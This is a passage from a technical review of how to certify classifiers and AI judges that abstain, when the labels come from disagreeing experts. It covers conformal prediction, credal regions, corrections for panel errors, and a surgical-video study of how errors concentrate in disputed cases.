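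The main test used the dermatology data from the previous section, where sets calibrated on voted labels fell 11 points short of the 73% target for aggregated opinions. With ten sampled labels per case, Monte Carlo conformal prediction reached the target on average over 100 random splits of the 1,949 cases, but the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. The smaller sets sometimes omitted serious conditions that dermatologists listed, including melanoma in one example.

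### E-values and credal regions

*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) removes the factor of 2 by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. An average of e-values is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another, so averaging does not weaken the guarantee.

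Let $S$ be a positive score that is larger when a label fits worse, such as $-\ln s(x,y)$. For each of the $m$ calibration sets, Gauthier and colleagues divide the new case's score by the average score of all $n+1$ cases. Because the cases are exchangeable, this ratio has expected value 1 for the new case's label. They average the ratios across the $m$ sets and include a label in the prediction set if the result is below $1/\alpha$. The prediction set then contains the new case's label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

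However, Markov's inequality can be very loose. At $\alpha=10\%$, the method leaves out a label only if its score is at least about ten times the average. If the average of $-\ln s$ is 0.5, the method leaves out only labels to which the network assigns a probability below about 0.7%. If those scores followed an exponential distribution, an ordinary conformal method would leave out any label with a probability below about 32%. Developers can choose a different score to reduce this difference, but a better theoretical guarantee doesn't ensure smaller or more useful sets.

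Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, avoid sampling labels altogether. They predict a set of possible opinion distributions, called a credal region. Each calibration case has one distribution $\lambda$, such as its vote fractions, and one score,

$$e(x,\lambda)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,s(x,k).$$

The region for a new case contains every distribution that scores at least $\tau$, a threshold taken from the ranked calibration scores. Each case contributes a single score, so the scores are exchangeable and the region contains the new case's distribution with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

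Suppose there are two labels and $\tau=0.58$. If the network gives "positive" a probability of 90%, the region contains every distribution in which at least 60% of experts say "positive". If the network gives it only 60%, the region contains only distributions in which at least 90% of experts do. The less certain prediction therefore gets a narrower region, closer to unanimity, which excludes the network's own estimate. The guarantee still holds on average over cases, but with this score a region's width is a poor measure of doubt. Caprio and colleagues note that other researchers have explored different scores.

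The label set for a region is the smallest set that has a probability of at least, say, 90% under every distribution in the region. If the region also has a 90% guarantee, the set contains a randomly chosen expert's label with probability at least $0.9\times0.9=81\%$. In the example, the set for the confident case contains both labels, and the set for the doubtful case contains only "positive".

All of these methods bound set coverage but not selective risk, even if the system answers only when the set contains a single label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 cases have single-label sets, 80 of them wrong, and 20 of the 600 larger sets omit the right label. Set coverage is 90%, but selective risk is 80/400, or 20%. To certify selective risk against individual experts, developers need a bound on the average loss of the answered cases, such as the one based on fractional losses.

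### An AI judge that abstains

Individual opinions can also go into the confidence score instead of the loss. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two responses to the same request people would prefer. Developers use such judges to compare AI systems when human ratings would cost too much. The aim is to certify that, when the judge answers, it agrees with the human label at least, say, 90% of the time.

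The confidence measure, called Simulated Annotators, prompts the model once for each of $N$ human annotators, usually five. Each prompt contains up to five of that person's past choices, and the model then makes its own choice. The researchers average the model's probabilities for each option over the $N$ prompts and use the larger average as the confidence. If different annotators' examples lead the model to different choices, the confidence is low.

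With GPT-4-turbo as the judge on a set of chat responses, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 9.5%, from 21.7% with the model's ordinary output probability. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the gap was 11.3%, so most of the improvement on that dataset came from averaging several prompts. The real choices mattered more on a set of summaries, where the gap fell from 19.6% to 7.9% with random choices and to 3.9% with real ones.

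Jung and colleagues set the threshold by combining the exact binomial bound on the disagreement rate with fixed-sequence testing. If the simulated annotators resemble real people poorly, coverage falls but the guarantee still holds.

They then arrange several judges in a cascade. A small model, Mistral-7B, answers if its confidence passes its threshold. Otherwise the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains. Each judge has its own threshold, set in the same way.

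The table compares the cascade with simpler ways of using GPT-4-turbo on two datasets, TL;DR (summaries with several human ratings each) and ChatArena (conversations with chatbots). Each number is based on 1,000 random splits, with 500 calibration cases and $\delta=0.1$. "Success" is the share of splits in which agreement on the test cases reached the target.

| Method | TL;DR coverage | Success at 90% target | ChatArena coverage | Success at 85% target |
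|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, always answers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, answers if confidence reaches the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, uncertified threshold from calibration data | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The uncertified threshold missed its target about half the time, as expected from Zhou and Wang's simulations. The certified cascade met its target in slightly more than the guaranteed 90% of splits, with similar coverage. The splits reuse the same data, so they don't test the judge on new kinds of requests. All three models are also old, so we can infer little from the coverage figures about what current models would achieve.

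The cascade sent most ChatArena cases to the two cheaper models, but with five simulated annotators it still cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every case. With one simulated annotator, it cost about a third less than the GPT-4-turbo baseline, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Jung and colleagues also collected three to five new human ratings for ChatArena cases to see which kinds of cases the system abstained on. With a target of 90%, an average of 81.5% of the raters chose the more popular response when the system abstained, and 90.2% did when it answered. The system therefore abstained more often on disputed cases. Simple features such as the relative length of the responses did not differ significantly between the cases it abstained on and those it answered.

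The certificate bounds disagreement with the majority of several raters on TL;DR, but with a single person on ChatArena, which has only one human label per case. If the new raters are typical, even a judge that always chose the majority's preference would disagree with about one person in ten on the cases it answered, so a target of 90% agreement leaves almost no room for the judge's own mistakes.

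## Can a bound against expert votes become a bound against the truth?

In some tasks, the correct answer can be established without expert votes. A biopsy shows whether a skin lesion is malignant, while a panel of dermatologists can only judge it from a photograph. A certificate based on the panel's labels limits how often the classifier contradicts the panel. To limit how often the classifier is wrong, developers also need to know how often the panel is wrong, and how often both make the same mistake.

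### Two ways to correct the observed risk

Let $R$ be the selective risk against the truth, $R_{\text{obs}}$ the selective risk against the panel's label, and $e$ the panel's error rate, all among answered cases. With two classes, the classifier contradicts the panel exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. If the panel's errors are independent of the classifier's, then

$$R_{\text{obs}}=R(1-e)+(1-R)e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{R_{\text{obs}}-e}{1-2e}.$$

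If the classifier disagrees with the panel on 8% of answered cases and the panel is wrong on 5% of them, the classifier's true risk is $0.03/0.9$, or 3.3%. This is lower than the 8% disagreement rate because the panel is wrong in most of the disagreements.

This correction gives developers an incentive to overestimate the panel's errors. If the panel is actually wrong on only 2% of cases, the same observed risk means a true risk of 6.3%. A safe correction therefore needs a lower limit on $e$. It also needs $e$ to be below one half. If $R_{\text{obs}}$ is smaller than $e$, the formula gives a negative risk, which means the errors aren't independent.

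A second bound needs no independence. Whenever the classifier is wrong, either it contradicts the panel or the panel is wrong too. Hence

$$R\le R_{\text{obs}}+e,$$

which gives 13% in the example. This holds for any number of classes.

To see how far apart the two figures can be, take 1,000 answered cases with 80 contradictions and 50 panel errors. If the classifier is right on all 50 of the panel's errors, those cases are among the 80 contradictions, and the classifier has made only 30 mistakes. If it repeats all 50 errors, they count as agreements. All 80 contradictions are then the classifier's own mistakes, and it has made 130 in total. In general, with $c$ for the share of answered cases on which both are wrong,

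$$R=R_{\text{obs}}-e+2c.$$

Independence makes $c$ very small, at about 0.2% here, so the corrected figure of 3.3% is close to the lowest possible value of 3%.

### Why classifiers share the experts' mistakes

A classifier trained on expert labels learns to predict what the experts will say, including their consistent mistakes. Suppose that 90% of lesions of one unusual kind are malignant, but the panel recognizes only 5% of the malignant ones and never calls a benign one malignant, so it labels 4.5% of these lesions malignant. A network that has learned this pattern answers "benign" with about 95% confidence. It contradicts the panel on 4.5% of the lesions and is wrong on 90%. The panel is wrong on 85.5%, so the network's true risk on these lesions equals its rate of disagreement with the panel plus the panel's error rate.

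Abstention doesn't remove such cases, because the confidence score is high wherever the votes are predictable. For the same reason, $e$ must be the panel's error rate among answered cases. If the panel is wrong on 5% of all cases and the classifier answers 40% of all cases, the panel could be wrong on up to 12.5% of the answered ones.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, show when a classifier that predicts noisy labels well also predicts the true labels well. Their results concern excess risk, which is a classifier's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. If every label has the same probability $\rho$ of being wrong, the excess risk against the truth is at most the excess risk against the noisy labels divided by $1-2\rho$, the same factor as in the correction above. Their theorem also allows the probability of a wrong label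 to depend on the input and its true class, but it limits how much this probability can differ between the two classes, especially for inputs whose true class is uncertain. The unusual lesions violate that condition, since the best prediction of the votes is "benign" and the best prediction of the truth is "malignant". The theorem also applies to the error rate over all cases, not to selective risk.

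### Estimating the experts' errors from their votes

Without any verified cases, developers can try to infer the error rates from the pattern of votes. The classic method is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which Xiang and colleagues list among the ways to handle disagreement in training. It assumes that each case has an unknown true class $t$, and that expert $j$ votes for class $k$ with probability $\theta^{(j)}_{tk}$ when the truth is $t$. If $\pi_t$ is the share of cases in class $t$, the votes $v_1,\dots,v_J$ on a case have probability

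$$\sum_t \pi_t\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta^{(j)}_{t\,v_j}.$$

The model estimates how common each class is, each expert's error rates, and the probability that each case truly belongs to each class. The fitting algorithm usually starts from the majority labels, estimates how often each expert departs from them, uses those rates to reweight the votes, and repeats until the estimates converge.

The product in the formula expresses conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same true class, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This makes it possible to infer error rates from disagreement. If two experts are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, they disagree on $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of cases. Conversely, a disagreement rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%, provided that the experts do better than chance. The majority vote of three such experts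 is wrong on 2.8% of cases.

Now suppose that all the experts give the same wrong label on 5% of cases, and that on the rest they make independent errors 10% of the time. Any two of them disagree on 17.1% of cases. The model then gives an error rate of 9.4% for each expert and 2.5% for the majority of three, but the majority is wrong on 7.7% of cases. With three experts, if the two classes are equally common and the shared mistakes are split evenly between them, the model reproduces the frequency of every voting pattern exactly, so no test on the votes alone can detect the shared mistakes. Votes from more experts might reveal an excess of unanimous cases, but not whether the unanimous votes are right.

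If these rates also hold among answered cases, developers who add the model's 2.5% to an observed risk of 8% would report a limit of 10.5%, but the true risk could be as high as 15.7%. Some correlation between errors is almost inevitable, because a subtle malignant lesion is harder for everyone than an obvious one. If the experts disagree about a standard rather than a fact, the model still assigns a "true class" to every case, but that class only summarizes the votes.

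*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) treats each expert as one possible labelling rule instead of estimating separate error rates. All mixtures of these rules form a credal set, similar to the credal regions described earlier. For a fixed population of cases, the paper proves that the greatest distance between two members of the set equals the highest disagreement rate between any two experts, which developers can measure directly. So if no two experts disagree on more than 12% of the answered cases, a classifier that contradicts one expert on 8% of them contradicts any other on at most 20%.

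The guarantee applies to the truth only if the truth is in the set. If all the experts make the same mistakes on 5% of cases and agree on the rest, the set contains only one rule and the measured uncertainty is zero, even though that rule is wrong on 5% of cases.

### Conformal prediction with noisy labels

Most research on errors in calibration labels concerns conformal prediction, so it bounds the coverage of prediction sets rather than selective risk. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on one annotator's labels, then checked how often its prediction sets contained the majority label of about 50 annotators. The single annotator differed from the majority on about 5% of images. With a coverage target of 90%, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, because the differing labels had loosened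 the threshold and made the sets larger.

Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*, give a general condition for this. Let $s$ be a score that is larger when a label fits a case worse, with $s(X,\tilde Y)$ for the noisy label and $s(X,Y)$ for the true one. If

$$P\big(s(X,\tilde Y)\le t\big)\le P\big(s(X,Y)\le t\big)\quad\text{for every }t,$$

then set coverage of the true label is at least the target. The condition usually holds when errors make the labels more variable, but developers can't check it directly because they don't have the true labels' scores.

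Some labelling errors invalidate the guarantee. In a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels, random errors raised set coverage to around 94%, but relabelling the rarest classes as the most common one pushed it below the 90% target. Einbinder and colleagues note that the second pattern is not uncommon in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormal finding as normal. They also prove that, for any noise that changes the label distribution, there is at least one score function for which calibrating on the noisy labels gives lower set coverage than calibrating on clean ones.

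Majority labels can fail for a related reason. Stutz and colleagues simulated three overlapping classes with known true labels and gave every case the most probable label for its input, as a large, well-informed panel would. Prediction sets calibrated to contain 95% of these voted labels contained far fewer of the true ones. Here the calibration labels varied less than the target labels, whereas in the CIFAR experiment they varied more. Selective risk has the same problem. If 80% of lesions with a certain appearance are malignant and the panel calls all of them malignant, a classifier that does the same never contradicts the panel but misclassifies 20% of these lesions.

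Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, show how to calculate the effect of label noise on coverage for each class. Calibration fixes the share of cases *labelled* malignant whose prediction sets include "malignant". The guarantee should concern cases that *are* malignant, and the share for those cases can be higher or lower.

Suppose the sets include "malignant" for 90% of lesions labelled malignant. Suppose also that a tenth of those lesions are really benign, mislabelled at random, and that the sets include "malignant" for 45% of benign lesions. If $F$ is the share of truly malignant lesions whose sets include "malignant", then $0.9F+0.1\times0.45=0.9$, so $F$ is 95% and the sets are larger than necessary.

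Suppose instead that the experts' only error is to miss the fifth of malignant lesions that look benign. Those lesions are not among the cases labelled malignant, so they don't affect the threshold for that class. If the prediction sets include "malignant" for 90% of the other malignant lesions but only 10% of the missed ones, set coverage for malignant lesions is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$.

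Sesia and colleagues correct the first kind of error by solving such equations for all classes at once. They need the probability of each true class given each observed label, or at least a confidence region for the inverse of that table of probabilities. They also assume that, among cases of the same true class, labelling errors don't depend on the input, so an obvious melanoma is as likely to be mislabelled as a subtle one. This assumption may suit labels randomized to protect privacy, but it is implausible for expert errors, and the second example shows what can happen when it fails.

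Later methods mostly keep these requirements. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, provided the noise level is known. Earlier finite-sample guarantees become useless with many classes, so the paper derives a different one. In its tests, however, the methods reached the required set coverage even without the added safety margin. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects thresholds that the system updates as new labels arrive, but only for uniform noise at a known rate.

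*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) illustrates the gain from correcting for label noise. At a contamination level of 20%, the correction reduced set coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% and average set size from 1.54 to 1.47 labels. The corrected method had been given the exact process that corrupted the labels.

*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) tries to estimate the missing error rates from noisy labels alone. For each class, the method searches for a large enough group of inputs that annotators most consistently label as that class, then estimates the error rates from that group's labels. If experts err mainly on hard cases, these groups will contain mostly easy cases, and the estimates will be too low.

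### Random errors and selective risk

Einbinder and colleagues extend their results to other losses, such as the share of objects in a photograph that a prediction set misses. The extension requires a loss that never increases as the set grows, and selective risk lacks this property. For selective risk, however, the binary formula can be rewritten as $R_{\text{obs}}=R+e(1-2R)$, which shows that independent label errors make a classifier look worse than it is, as long as it is right more than half the time.

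A certificate against the noisy labels is then also valid against the truth, but it can greatly reduce coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by flipping calibration labels at random. With 5% of labels flipped, the system abstained on nearly half of the questions. With 10% flipped, even a perfect classifier has an observed risk of 10%, and the system stayed within its risk limit but answered only 8.5% of the questions.

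*IntroConformal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a system that filters a vision-language model's claims about images. Flipping 15% of the calibration labels raised abstention from 25% to 77%, while the measured risk fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, against a limit of 10%. Both papers describe this as graceful degradation. But random flips are the favourable case, and *IntroConformal* warns that systematic annotator bias could make the threshold too permissive.

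### Verifying a random sample

Developers who can find out the truth for some cases don't need a model of the experts' errors. They can split $\delta$ between two bounds:

1. Choose the threshold and bound the observed risk against the panel's labels, allowing a failure probability of $\delta/2$. If they searched over thresholds, this bound has to account for the search.
2. Draw a random sample of new cases that the system answers at this threshold. Obtain both the panel's label and the truth for each, and compute the exact binomial bound on $e$, again with $\delta/2$.
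3. Add the two bounds.

The chance that either bound fails is at most $\delta$, so their sum is an upper limit on the true selective risk with probability at least $1-\delta$, however closely the classifier imitates the panel.

Suppose the classifier contradicts the panel on 80 of 1,000 answered calibration cases. With $\delta=0.1$, the bound on the observed risk is 9.6%. The total depends on the verified sample:

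| Verified answered cases | Panel errors found | Bound on $e$ | Limit on the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% | about 15% |
| 200 | 0 | 1.5% | about 11% |
| 200 | 10 | 8.3% | about 18% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.3% | about 16% |

It takes at least 59 verified cases to show that the panel's error rate is at most 5%, and at least 299 to show that it is at most 1%. If the panel's true error rate on answered cases is 5%, no amount of verification will bring the bound against the truth below 13%.

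Developers can tighten the bound at no extra cost by counting only the panel errors that the classifier repeats, since its other mistakes already count as disagreements with the panel. If it repeats only one of the 10 panel errors in 200 cases, the bound falls from 18% to about 12%.

Developers could also ignore the panel, count the classifier's errors on the verified cases, and use all of $\delta$ for one bound. For 200 cases, this gives a limit of 5.8% if the classifier makes 7 errors and 16.6% if it makes 26, which is roughly the worst-case error rate of 13%. Both limits are lower than the 18% from adding the bounds. Adding them helps when there are many panel labels and few panel errors. For example, if the classifier contradicts the panel on 400 of 5,000 answered cases and the panel makes no errors on 100 verified ones, the sum is 11.6%, while a direct count of 8 classifier errors in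 100 gives 12.7%. Developers can avoid the multiplicity problem by choosing the method before they see the verified results.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses the direct approach for a system already in operation. It requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and bounds the fraction of answers that are wrong. The bound remains valid however often the operator checks it.

The sample has to be random, which is the hardest requirement to meet in medicine. Clinics biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so their records contain few of the harmless-looking cancers that both the panel and the classifier miss. Stutz and colleagues note that establishing a patient's actual condition usually requires invasive and expensive tests. Following patients long enough to see whether a cancer appears may be a substitute, but it delays the certificate and can also miss cases.

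## Does a bound on the overall error rate protect disputed cases?

A limit on the overall false-confirmation rate caps the number of errors, but the errors can still cluster in one kind of case. In the surgical study, Xiang and colleagues set thresholds that held the overall rate at about 10%, but the system wrongly confirmed 17–21% of the disputed videos, in which one of three experts had judged that the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety. They argue that this concentration of errors results from the way small panels produce labels, and that a more accurate system can make it worse.

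### The videos and their votes

The data come from a public competition run by a society of endoscopic surgeons. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each video covers the 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip. The organizers were in contact with 106 potential raters and required them to match at least 75% of the experts' ratings in an exam, which left twenty raters. Software assigned the videos in batches of 20 until each video had three independent ratings.

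The 700 training videos received the following votes:

| Raters who marked all three criteria | Videos | Positive by majority on each criterion | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0 | 360 (clear) |
| 1 | 146 | 11 | 135 (disputed) |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 104 | 104 | 0 |

Of the 495 negative videos, 135 (27%) were disputed. The other 360 are clear negatives, which no rater judged sufficient.

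Xiang and colleagues explain where errors fall using the panel model introduced earlier, where $q$ is a video's expert share. The model treats the three raters as a random draw from the pool, so whether a video is disputed depends partly on chance. The batches could break the assumption of a random draw. For example, if they followed the order in which hospitals sent their videos, one lenient rater might have judged many videos from the same hospital. Outsiders cannot check this because the organizers have not released the raters' identities.

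### Why high-scoring negatives are mostly disputed

In a large pool, a video with expert share $q$ gets exactly one favourable vote with probability $3q(1-q)^2$ and none with probability $(1-q)^3$. The panel rejects it either way. Among rejected videos with that share, the disputed fraction is

$$\frac{3q(1-q)^2}{(1-q)^3+3q(1-q)^2}=\frac{3q}{1+2q}.$$

| Expert share $q$ | Panel accepts | One vote of three (disputed) | No votes (clear) | Disputed fraction of rejections |
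|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8% | 24.3% | 72.9% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 21.6% | 44.1% | 34.3% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.92 |

If 80% of the pool supports a video, a three-member panel rejects it only when at least two members come from the dissenting fifth. All three rarely do, so the vote to reject is nearly always two to one. A good scorer (the model that produces the confidence score) ranks videos with this much support near the top, so its highest-scoring negatives are mostly disputed.

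Suppose that, of 1,000 videos, 600 have an expert share of 0.1, 200 a share of 0.5 and 200 a share of 0.8. On average, panels of three reject 704 of them, 240 by two votes to one and 464 unanimously. A random scorer ranks the videos at random. A coarse scorer gives one score to the 600 videos with a share of 0.1 and a higher score to the other 400. An ideal scorer ranks all the videos by expert share. Each scorer confirms videos from the top of its ranking, breaking ties at random, until it has wrongly confirmed 10% of the negatives.

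| Scorer | Positives confirmed | Negatives wrongly confirmed | Disputed negatives wrongly confirmed | Clear negatives wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Coarse | 55% | 10% | 22.9% | 3.3% |
| Ideal | 77% | 10% | 23.5% | 3.0% |

The ideal scorer confirms the most positives and also makes the most errors on disputed videos.

### Two theorems about accuracy and disputed cases

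Xiang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this pattern holds for any mix of expert shares. Among all rules that use only the video and have the same overall false-confirmation rate $\alpha$, the rule that confirms the videos with the largest expert shares has the highest sensitivity, meaning the share of positives it confirms. It also has the highest false-confirmation rate on disputed videos. That rate is at least $\alpha$, and the rate on clear negatives is at most $\alpha$.

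The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result about the best way to spend a fixed allowance of errors. To confirm as many positives as possible, a rule should start with the videos for which the ratio of the chance of being positive to the chance of being negative is highest. For a panel of three, that ratio is

$$\frac{3q^2-2q^3}{(1-q)^2(1+2q)},$$

which rises with $q$. Someone who wanted to confirm as many *disputed* negatives as possible with the same allowance would rank videos by the chance of being disputed divided by the chance of being negative. This is the $3q/(1+2q)$ from above, which also rises with $q$. Both aims lead to the same ranking, so the rule that is best at the first is also best at the second.

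Theorem 2 covers scorers that fall short of the ideal. The score is now an increasing function of the expert share plus random noise,

$$S=\eta(q)+\sigma Z,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. The developers keep the overall false-confirmation rate at $\alpha$ throughout. As $\sigma$ falls, neither the sensitivity nor the false-confirmation rate on disputed videos decreases, and the rate on clear negatives does not increase. With very large noise, every group's rate approaches $\alpha$. With no noise, the rates are those of the ideal rule in Theorem 1.

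This holds because anyone with the cleaner score could produce the noisier one by adding random numbers to it, and so could use any rule based on the noisier score. The best rule based on the cleaner score must therefore do at least as well at confirming positives and at confirming disputed negatives. But the theorem only covers scorers that are noisier or cleaner versions of one another. Two networks with different designs usually make different mistakes, in which case the more accurate one need not make more errors on disputed videos.

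Both theorems also depend on holding the overall error rate fixed. In the example, if the ideal scorer only had to match the coarse scorer's sensitivity of 55%, it could use a stricter threshold and would wrongly confirm about 7% of the disputed videos, compared with the coarse scorer's 23%. A better score is thus safer for disputed cases if developers use it to make fewer errors. Calibrating to a fixed average rate instead loosens the threshold until the error rate reaches the allowed limit.

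The theorems also apply outside surgery, whenever developers calibrate a yes-or-no decision against the majority vote of a small panel drawn at random from a larger pool. Xiang and colleagues also prove a version for a fixed panel whose members differ in strictness.

### How the overall rate divides between groups

A simple identity shows how much room an overall limit leaves. Let $\pi$ be the disputed share of negative cases. Then

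$$F_{\text{all}}=\pi F_{\text{disputed}}+(1-\pi)F_{\text{clear}},$$

where each $F$ is a false-confirmation rate. If the overall rate stays fixed, any reduction in errors on clear cases has to reappear among the disputed ones, where it raises the rate by $(1-\pi)/\pi$ times as much. In the surgical training set, $\pi$ is 27% and this factor is 2.7.

An overall error rate of 10% allows about 50 false confirmations among the 495 negative training videos. If the rate on clear videos is 6%, about 22 of those errors are on clear videos and 28 are on disputed ones, which gives a disputed rate of 21%. If a better scorer halves the clear rate to 3% and the developers recalibrate to 10% overall, the 11 errors avoided on clear videos are replaced by 11 more on disputed ones, and the disputed rate rises to 29%.

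The identity is arithmetic, so it holds without the panel model. In the worst case, every error falls on a disputed video and the disputed rate reaches $F_{\text{all}}/\pi$, or 37%. An overall bound can therefore protect disputed cases only if it is much stricter than the limit intended for them. To guarantee a disputed rate of at most 10% from the overall bound alone, the developers would have to certify an overall rate of at most 2.7%.

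### Where the errors fell in the training videos

Xiang and colleagues used cross-fitting to measure how errors were divided on the 700 training videos. They split the videos into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on other parts. They chose each threshold on four parts and counted errors on the fifth. The table gives the results for three scorers, all built on the same pretrained image model. The "frozen" scorer uses the model's features unchanged, the "frame" scorer adapts part of the model to surgical images, and the "temporal" scorer also uses earlier seconds of the video.

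| Scorer | All negatives | Disputed | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10.1% | 17.0% | 7.5% |
| Frame | 9.9% | 20.7% | 5.8% |
| Temporal | 10.1% | 20.7% | 6.1% |

The thresholds in the table bound the overall error rate only on average over calibration sets. Requiring the bound to hold with high probability hardly helped, as the resulting threshold still wrongly confirmed 17–18% of disputed videos. The excess error on disputed videos comes from averaging the error rate over all cases, which a smaller $\delta$ does not change.

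Lowering $\alpha$, the limit on the overall error rate, reduces errors on disputed videos, though not always in proportion. Cutting $\alpha$ from 20% to 5% reduced the frame scorer's error rate on these videos from 39.3% to 12.6%, still two and a half times the limit. The temporal scorer's rate fell from 39.3% to 8.9%.

The evidence that higher accuracy makes the problem worse is weaker. Across eleven scorers, the rank correlation between accuracy (AUC for telling positive videos from negative ones) and the false-confirmation rate was 0.89 for disputed cases and −0.76 for clear ones. Both signs agree with Theorem 2, but the scorers share the same videos, and nine of them are similar temporal networks. When the researchers resampled the videos and recalibrated each time, the 95% interval for the disputed-case correlation ran from −0.03 to 0.92. The increase from the frozen to the frame scorer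 was five disputed videos out of 135, which was not statistically significant. On the held-out test videos, the less accurate of two scorers made more errors on disputed cases.

Xiang and colleagues' panel model provides a second check. It describes the spread of expert shares with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, fitted to the vote counts without using any scorer. The fitted model predicts 362, 136, 102 and 101 videos with zero, one, two and three votes, close to the observed 360, 146, 90 and 104. At an overall error rate of 10%, it predicts an error rate on disputed videos of 13% for a scorer with an AUROC of 0.62, rising toward 30% for the ideal scorer. The eleven scorers' results follow these predictions, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlation is.

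Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for confidence scores fitted to majority labels. They assume the scores are about equally high however much the annotators disagree, and that the majority's share shrinks as disagreement grows. Under these assumptions, the expected gap between a case's score and the share of annotators who support the answer never shrinks as disagreement grows. A score of 95% is 5 points too high if 90% of annotators support the answer and 35 points too high if 60% do. In the simulation described earlier, the remaining error was concentrated in the ambiguous cases.

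### Two small replications

Xiang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two other surgical datasets and treated both results as a source of hypotheses, not as confirmation.

The first, Endoscapes2023, has 155 development cases, of which 20 are disputed and 89 are clear negatives. Across seven scorers, the number of disputed cases wrongly confirmed ranged from three to six. This number had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on individual frames (interval 0.06 to 0.95), but its correlation with AUROC for whole cases, the measure used in the main analysis, was 0.59 and not significant. The same three annotators labelled every case, and 18 of the 20 disputed cases were accepted only by one particular annotator, so the result may reflect that annotator's leniency.

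The scorers in this dataset illustrate the identity. Their AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.77 for positives against clear negatives, but only from 0.49 to 0.61, close to chance, for positives against disputed negatives. The better scorers had mostly learned to reject clear negatives, which left more of the fixed error allowance for disputed ones.

The second replication used 56 cases from *Cholec80-CVS*, 19 of them disputed, and found no clear association (a correlation of 0.31, $p=0.50$). Annotators gave each criterion 0 to 2 points, and Xiang and colleagues called a negative case disputed if it scored at least 3 of the 6 possible points. "Disputed" therefore means a near miss here, not a split vote. Two teams, each made up of an experienced surgeon and a resident, independently scored 40 videos each, and all four people discussed the cases that either team considered unreliable. These scores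 have little connection with random panels of three, so the lack of a clear association is weak evidence about the theorems.

### Is the scorer wrong, or only the panel?

In the 1,000-video example, the ideal scorer wrongly confirms about 56 disputed videos. For 19 of them, 80% of the expert pool would accept the video, and the panel rejected it only because of who happened to be on it. These cases strengthen the earlier objection that a system may be marked wrong for agreeing with most of the pool. Xiang and colleagues give three replies, which depend on different assumptions.

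The researchers' first reply is the audit argument described earlier, that a hospital would check the system against an independent panel. Using the panel's verdict as the reference label requires no statistical model. The researchers overstate the argument slightly when they call the false-confirmation rate the probability that an independent panel would reject a confirmation. That probability is the selective risk. The argument holds for either rate because the panel's votes played no part in the system's decision.

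The second reply is that the excess of errors on disputed videos doesn't depend on the fitted beta distribution. With only three votes per video, many distributions of expert shares would produce the same vote counts. Xiang and colleagues used linear programming to search all the distributions for a pool of twenty experts that reproduce the observed counts exactly. At an overall error rate of 10%, the ideal scorer's error rate on disputed videos was between 17% and 31% for every one of them. The vote counts are therefore enough to establish the excess, provided that the panels were drawn at random and sampling error in the counts is ignored. But this range still counts errors against the panel's label, so it doesn't address the complaint that the panel may be in the minority.

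The third reply takes up that complaint. It relies on the fitted model because, as noted earlier, the votes alone do not settle how often the pool would side with the panel. The objection concerns only the disputed videos that the system confirms. For these, the model gives:

| Among disputed videos confirmed at an overall rate of 10% | Scorer with an AUROC of 0.84 | Ideal scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the pool would also reject | 56% | 23% |
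| A fresh panel of three would reject | 57% | 39% |

The study's own scorers have an AUROC of about 0.84. Xiang and colleagues conclude that at this level the errors are mostly real failures, and that with near-ideal scorers the errors become cases in which the system overrides a substantial minority of experts. They consider neither kind of error acceptable in a system meant to confirm safety.

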